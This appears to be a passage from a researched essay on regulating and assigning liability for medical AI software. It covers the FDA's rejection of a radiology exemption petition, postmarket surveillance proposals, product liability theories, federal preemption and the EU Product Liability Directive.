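### A petition to replace review with monitoring

A dispute over radiology software tested how far regulators can rely on this kind of evidence. On 22 October 2025, the Australian company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review, including programs that detect suspected cancers or move urgent scans up the queue. The FDA's notice *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025), published on 29 December under docket FDA-2025-P-5560, gives the terms. A maker would qualify if it already had a clearance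 for a related product and adopted a "robust post-market plan", along with measures on transparency and training.

Harrison.ai argued in *Closing the AI innovation gap* that slow regulation also causes harm. It cited a projected shortage of up to 42,000 US radiologists by 2033 and put AI's share of US diagnostic radiology tasks at around 1%. Most of the 45 or more public comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America accepted that the problems were real but called the exemption inadequate and potentially harmful. The American College of Radiology suggested that accreditation could add a safeguard beyond oversight of makers and devices, an idea close to the local oversight Evans favours.

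By law, the petition would have succeeded automatically if the FDA had not answered within 180 days. The agency rejected it on 1 April 2026, less than three weeks before the deadline. One test for an exemption is whether users would readily notice a harmful change before it hurt anyone. Harrison.ai said that radiologists would, because they look at the same images. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA disagreed. When software marks a spot on a screening mammogram, the doctor often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

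The FDA also doubted that an earlier clearance shows a maker can be trusted with the next product. Over several years, the agency had put every application for one type of detection software on hold, in each case partly because of weak performance testing or results, although many of the makers already had an authorised product. Carey reports a further objection, that makers would have decided for themselves what monitoring their products needed and the FDA would have had no way to evaluate their plans. The agency recommended change control plans instead. Its reasons support Evans's view that evidence from use is valuable, since a biopsy result weeks later is often the only proof of which reading was right. They also show that such evidence cannot replace review before sale, because it arrives after patients have relied on the software.

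### Coleman's case for targeted surveillance

Monitoring every AI product this closely would be expensive, and some think it unnecessary. Kev Coleman of the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, and Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, would limit AI-specific surveillance to products that are both unpredictable and capable of moderate or serious harm. They call software unpredictable if it can give different outputs for the same input, either immediately or after some time (Coleman and Pencina, 2025, *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*). The FDA can already order a maker to study a product on the market, but it has said that its authority is limited and it lacks the resources to do much more. Heavy requirements would also favour rich hospitals over poor ones.

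Coleman and Pencina propose two methods. For software that adapts as it analyses new data, the maker's original test would be repeated at intervals, which would lengthen as long as the results stayed stable. For software whose design makes its outputs vary, hospitals would collect errors and signs of declining performance from their electronic records. Hospitals using the same product would pool their results in a shared registry that held only summary figures. Coleman and Pencina present this as an extension of Sentinel, the FDA's network for monitoring drug safety, so the model Evans described for drugs would apply to software after all. Keeping patients' records at their own hospitals would also ease the dispute over consent.

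Under their definition of unpredictability, a locked algorithm would escape the extra surveillance, even though its accuracy can fall when the patients change. Babic and colleagues count this decline among the main hazards of medical AI. Rerunning the original test would miss it too, because the test data describe patients from an earlier year, although Coleman and Pencina would allow hospitals to add their own data. In the example of groups A and B, a registry that pooled only totals would record an improvement. Because joining would be voluntary, the hospitals that took part might differ from those that did not, creating the same selection bias among hospitals that Evans fears among patients.

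## Who answers when changing software injures a patient

Monitoring may reveal that an update is hurting patients, but those already hurt have to sue for compensation. What they must prove depends on whether the court treats the software as a service or a product. A service provider is generally liable only for negligence, meaning carelessness. A product's maker can also face strict product liability, under which a patient can win without proving carelessness. The patient can also sue the doctor for malpractice.

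US courts have often treated software as a service, partly because it is intangible. In their 2022 chapter, Evans and Pasquale argued that FDA regulation changes this. Congress defines the FDA's power almost entirely as a list of product types, such as drugs, devices and food, and leaves health care services to the states. So when the FDA regulates a program as a device, it also decides that the program is a product. A state judge who disagreed would in effect find that the FDA had exceeded its powers, which is a question for the federal courts. Judges also defer heavily to the agency on scientific classifications. Evans and Pasquale concluded that state courts would probably accept the FDA's view, which would make product liability suits possible.

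In *AI and Data as Medical Devices*, editors Cohen, Minssen and colleagues (2022) write that this neatly resolves a distinction that had long troubled software cases. It may be less neat for generative AI devices that can perform a doctor's duties. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over them. If a federal court agreed with those experts, state courts would have no FDA classification to defer to.

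### What negligence law leaves out

Evans and Pasquale want these suits to fill gaps that an overstretched FDA leaves and negligence law often cannot close. Suppose a program reads scans better than doctors for most patients, but worse for a group that rarely appeared in its training data. Many states judge negligence by customary practice. If the custom is for a doctor to read the scan unaided, an injured patient from that group may be unable to show that anyone was negligent, even though the injury was predictable.

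Contracts make this worse, because software licences commonly shift liability to the hospital or require it to cover the developer's losses. Contracts for electronic record systems may also forbid hospitals from disclosing safety problems. A hospital with evidence that the developer was careless may therefore be unable to sue, while the patient, who can sue, lacks that evidence. Product liability offers a way around these contracts, because the patient never signed the licence and can sue any company in the supply chain.

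In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a licence gave the clinic final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses. The court therefore held that the developer owed no duty of care on those matters, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*. The ruling supports the complaint about negligence law, but it does not test the proposed remedy, because it was not based on product liability.

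Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that health care providers are asking the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. The FDA can impose duties on developers but cannot award damages to patients, so hospitals would still depend on state law and their contracts.

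### Software that doctors cannot follow

Evans and Pasquale first propose a suit against developers who escape FDA review by claiming that doctors can check the reasons for their software's advice. These developers could then argue that their software is a service. A doctor who relied mainly on the software, against the instructions on its label, would be liable for using it "off-label".

Evans and Pasquale would use a developer's claim that its software is explainable to prove that the software is defective. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, a product has a manufacturing defect if it "departs from its intended design", however careful the maker was. A developer that called its software explainable has stated that explainability is part of the intended design. The patient's lawyer could ask the doctor to tell the jury how the software reached its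 recommendation. If the doctor could not, Evans and Pasquale say, the patient would have proved the defect.

They do not address how a patient could show that software the FDA does not regulate is a product, when it has no FDA classification to mark it as one. The patient might argue that the software was always a device because no doctor can follow its reasoning. The patient would also have to show that the missing explanation caused the injury, perhaps because a doctor who had seen the reasons would have rejected the advice. If a doctor cannot explain the software in court, that may show only that the doctor was badly trained.

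### Software trained on the wrong data

In the second suit, the patient claims a design defect, meaning that the product is unreasonably dangerous even though the maker built it as intended. Evans and Pasquale expect courts to weigh the product's risks against its usefulness, which usually requires the patient to show that a reasonable alternative design existed at the time of sale. They treat the choice of training data as a central design decision. A patient could argue that the maker should have used a larger, more accurate or more representative dataset. One can almost always imagine a better dataset, so the parties would dispute whether using it was reasonable, given its cost, the delay and the data's availability. Evans and Pasquale concede that this makes "strict" liability for design much like negligence.

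Courts are reluctant to call information a defective product, partly because of the First Amendment. A rare exception involved a chart that a pilot relied on before a fatal air crash. Evans and Pasquale avoid this obstacle by arguing that the product is the software and that the data is only part of its design. Evans, Bihorac and Rosenthal later argued that software's advice to a doctor may be protected speech, an argument that could help a developer resist a product liability suit.

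A patient injured after an update could argue that the previous version was a reasonable alternative design, an argument Evans and Pasquale do not discuss. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the update that helped group A cut detection in group B from 80% to 60%. A patient in group B whose disease the new version missed could point out that the maker had already built, tested and sold something better for people like them. The maker would reply that the update found 16 more cases overall. But software that used the new version for group A and the old one for group B would find 836 cases, 20 more than the update. Whether that design was reasonable would depend partly on false alarms and whether the software could tell the groups apart.

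A pending lawsuit over the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, contains a similar claim. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. Two patients who had strokes after surgery have sued in Texas, and one suit alleges that the product was "arguably safer" before the change, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. The FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the change, and has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since. These reports cannot show what caused an injury, and the rise could partly reflect wider use. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its current owner says no credible evidence connects the AI to any injury.

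### When federal approval blocks a state suit

Some patients cannot sue because of preemption, the rule by which federal law displaces conflicting state law. Since 1976, federal law has barred states from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from or add to federal ones, and an injury suit can count as such a requirement. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let patients sue over a device with 510(k) clearance. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked a suit over a device with premarket approval. As Evans explained in 2020, premarket approval involves a finding that the specific product is safe and effective, and a state suit would impose different safety requirements. A 510(k) clearance involves no such finding. Even after premarket approval, a patient can bring a "parallel" claim if the maker's breach of a federal requirement caused the injury.

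Evans applied this reasoning to the Pre-Cert pilot and found it hard to see how reviewing the developer could block a state suit. The pilot has ended, but her point about 510(k) clearance still matters for most AI devices. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists TruDi under a 510(k) number, so preemption will probably not stop the Texas suits.

This arrangement protects the makers of the riskiest devices. Tschider, a law professor at Loyola University, estimates in *Medical Device Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that patients can sue the makers of 95% of devices on the market, but that premarket approval blocks most claims about the rest. Tschider thinks this is fair only if the FDA can judge the risks of those devices, and doubts that it can for AI.

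### A change control plan inside a premarket approval

Change control plans complicate preemption because the FDA does not examine each later version of the device. In spring 2019, Bloomberg Law asked several lawyers what the FDA's proposal would mean for preemption. Nathan Brown, an FDA lawyer, thought makers should keep their protection as long as changes stayed within the approval, because the agency would be approving the methodology as much as the device. David Ferrera, who leads a product liability practice, was unsure whether the new rules would be "rigorous enough to support preemption". John Sullivan, a defence lawyer, called it an "open question" what would happen if the algorithm changed beyond its approved scope.

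Tschider would have courts presume that software designed to keep learning differs from the approved version, and the maker would have to prove that it had not materially changed. The court would also ask whether the FDA had reviewed the aspect of the design that caused the injury. If the maker had skipped a required supplemental application, the suit could probably go ahead. Tschider wrote before Congress created change control plans, which remove the need for a supplement, so that last test would not apply to an update made under a plan.

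No court decision described in these works settles the matter, so what follows is inference. A patient hurt by an update that broke the terms of the plan would have a promising parallel claim. If the maker followed the plan and a loss of accuracy the FDA had agreed to tolerate caused the injury, Brown's argument is strong, because a jury that held the maker liable would be overruling the agency.

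The right outcome is less clear when the plan never measured the risk, such as when a plan with one overall target allows the update that harms group B. The FDA did not decide that this loss was acceptable, so Tschider's test would favour the patient. However, Tschider acknowledges that the Supreme Court has not yet accepted limited review or lack of expertise as a reason to deny preemption. Few products raise the problem so far because very few AI devices are in the highest risk class.

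### Defects that appear after the sale

Both of the proposed suits depend on the product's condition when it left the maker. Software that learns in use might be sound on delivery and dangerous a year later because of what it learned in one hospital. This is the hardest objection to the argument. Evans and Pasquale answered that the FDA had so far allowed only locked software onto the market, "which removes this concern".

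That was a weak answer even in 2022, because the FDA's public summaries did not show which algorithms were locked. It also leaves out updates, since a product under a change control plan can be locked between updates and still go through twelve versions in a year.

The time-of-sale rule probably works for updates that a maker tests and releases. A court could treat each version as a new product on its release date, and the maker could hardly blame anyone else for a change it designed. The patient would need to know which version was running on the day of the injury, so makers and hospitals would have to keep careful records. Hogan Lovells says early cases show that courts are still working out how to apply product liability to technology that keeps changing after sale.

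The defence lawyer Alexander (2026) points to another possible route, a duty to warn users of dangers discovered after the sale. A company that can update its software may have this duty because it can often notify users at the same time. Alexander also suggests that courts may make it easier to sue when software fails and only the manufacturer or its agents can alter it.

Software that retrains itself overnight in each hospital is a harder case, because nobody at the company releases the version that hurts the patient. The patient's best argument may be that the software was defective when the maker sold it, because it lacked adequate limits on its learning. A reasonable alternative design would be the same software with a rule that restores the last tested version when accuracy falls. Evans and Pasquale come close to this argument when they call for built-in restraints and then note that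 product liability has long worked alongside FDA oversight. The patient would still have to show that the rule would have prevented the injury, and a rule that tracked only overall accuracy would not have helped group B.

### Evans's earlier doubts about strict liability

Evans had been more wary of product liability two years earlier, in her 2020 essay on genetics. She complained that the FDA was ignoring product liability as a serious side effect of regulating software, and she found no mention of it in 2,845 pages of transcripts from the agency's workshops on gene sequencing. She accepted strict liability for software that processes a sequencing machine's signals, but preferred a negligence standard for software that interprets the genetic variants. Doctors and laboratory staff who interpret results are liable only for negligence, and the law has never made a human professional strictly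 liable for a wrong diagnosis.

She and Pasquale then recommended product liability as a way to improve software that advises on diagnosis and treatment. Her attitude to these suits had clearly changed, but she may still have drawn the same distinction between types of software. The interpretive software she defended in 2020 relied on public sources that doctors could check, whereas the explainability suit she proposed in 2022 targets software they cannot check. The suit over training data is close to negligence, which brings her two positions closer still.

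Evans's 2020 point about human diagnosis still applies to a neural network that diagnoses disease. If a doctor is liable only for carelessness, it is not obvious why the maker of software doing the same work should face a stricter rule. The closest Evans and Pasquale come to an answer is the practical argument that injured patients would struggle to prove negligence because developers' methods are so complex and sometimes secret.

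### Innovation and the recent US cases

Some scholars fear that product liability would discourage innovation and slow the spread of useful software. Evans and Pasquale accept that courts should weigh this concern carefully, but reply that injuries to people missing from the training data are predictable and need a remedy. They add that slower adoption may be justified if software injures people or entrenches unequal access to good care. They do not estimate how many patients would be worse off waiting for software that helps most people.

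The wider law on software has since moved in their direction. In a 2026 paper for the Washington Legal Foundation, Gerard Stegmaier and Eric Alexander argue that two recent verdicts in social media cases show liability expanding into areas that contracts used to govern. They write from the defence side and expect suits against other software companies, but leave open whether greater liability will "inhibit technological innovation or improve it".

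Courts decide whether software is a product in several ways, according to Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith. In 2023, a federal court in California compared individual features of social media platforms, such as parental controls, with tangible goods. In 2024, a federal court in Florida held that the dating app Grindr as a whole was a product, noting that the company had designed, mass-marketed and profited from it. Other courts allow claims about how software works but not about the content it expresses. Under that last approach, a claim about training data would be easier to bring than one about the wording of a program's advice.

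None of these cases depended on FDA regulation, so they do not test Evans and Pasquale's central argument, but they could make it less necessary. If courts come to treat software in general as a product, patients could sue the makers of software that had escaped FDA regulation, and the main difficulty with the explainability suit would disappear. Courts are still some way from doing so. In January 2026, Alexander found that the few decisions since early 2023 had produced no consensus. A Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would define AI systems as products, but Lanphear thinks it is unlikely to pass.

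### The European Union's answer

The European Union has addressed updates and learning through legislation. Its Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive will largely make claims against manufacturers easier to bring, according to Faegre Drinker's *Significant Drug & Device Developments of 2025* (2025). It covers software and AI even when a company supplies them as a service, and it bars contracts that waive liability, as Lanphear notes.

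Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software or updates within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that can still send out updates counts as having control. The maker of an alarm that retrained itself overnight in a Paris hospital therefore could not escape liability just by proving that the alarm was sound on delivery. In Houston, the patient would first have to persuade a court either to look beyond the day of sale or to find that the flaw was in the original design.
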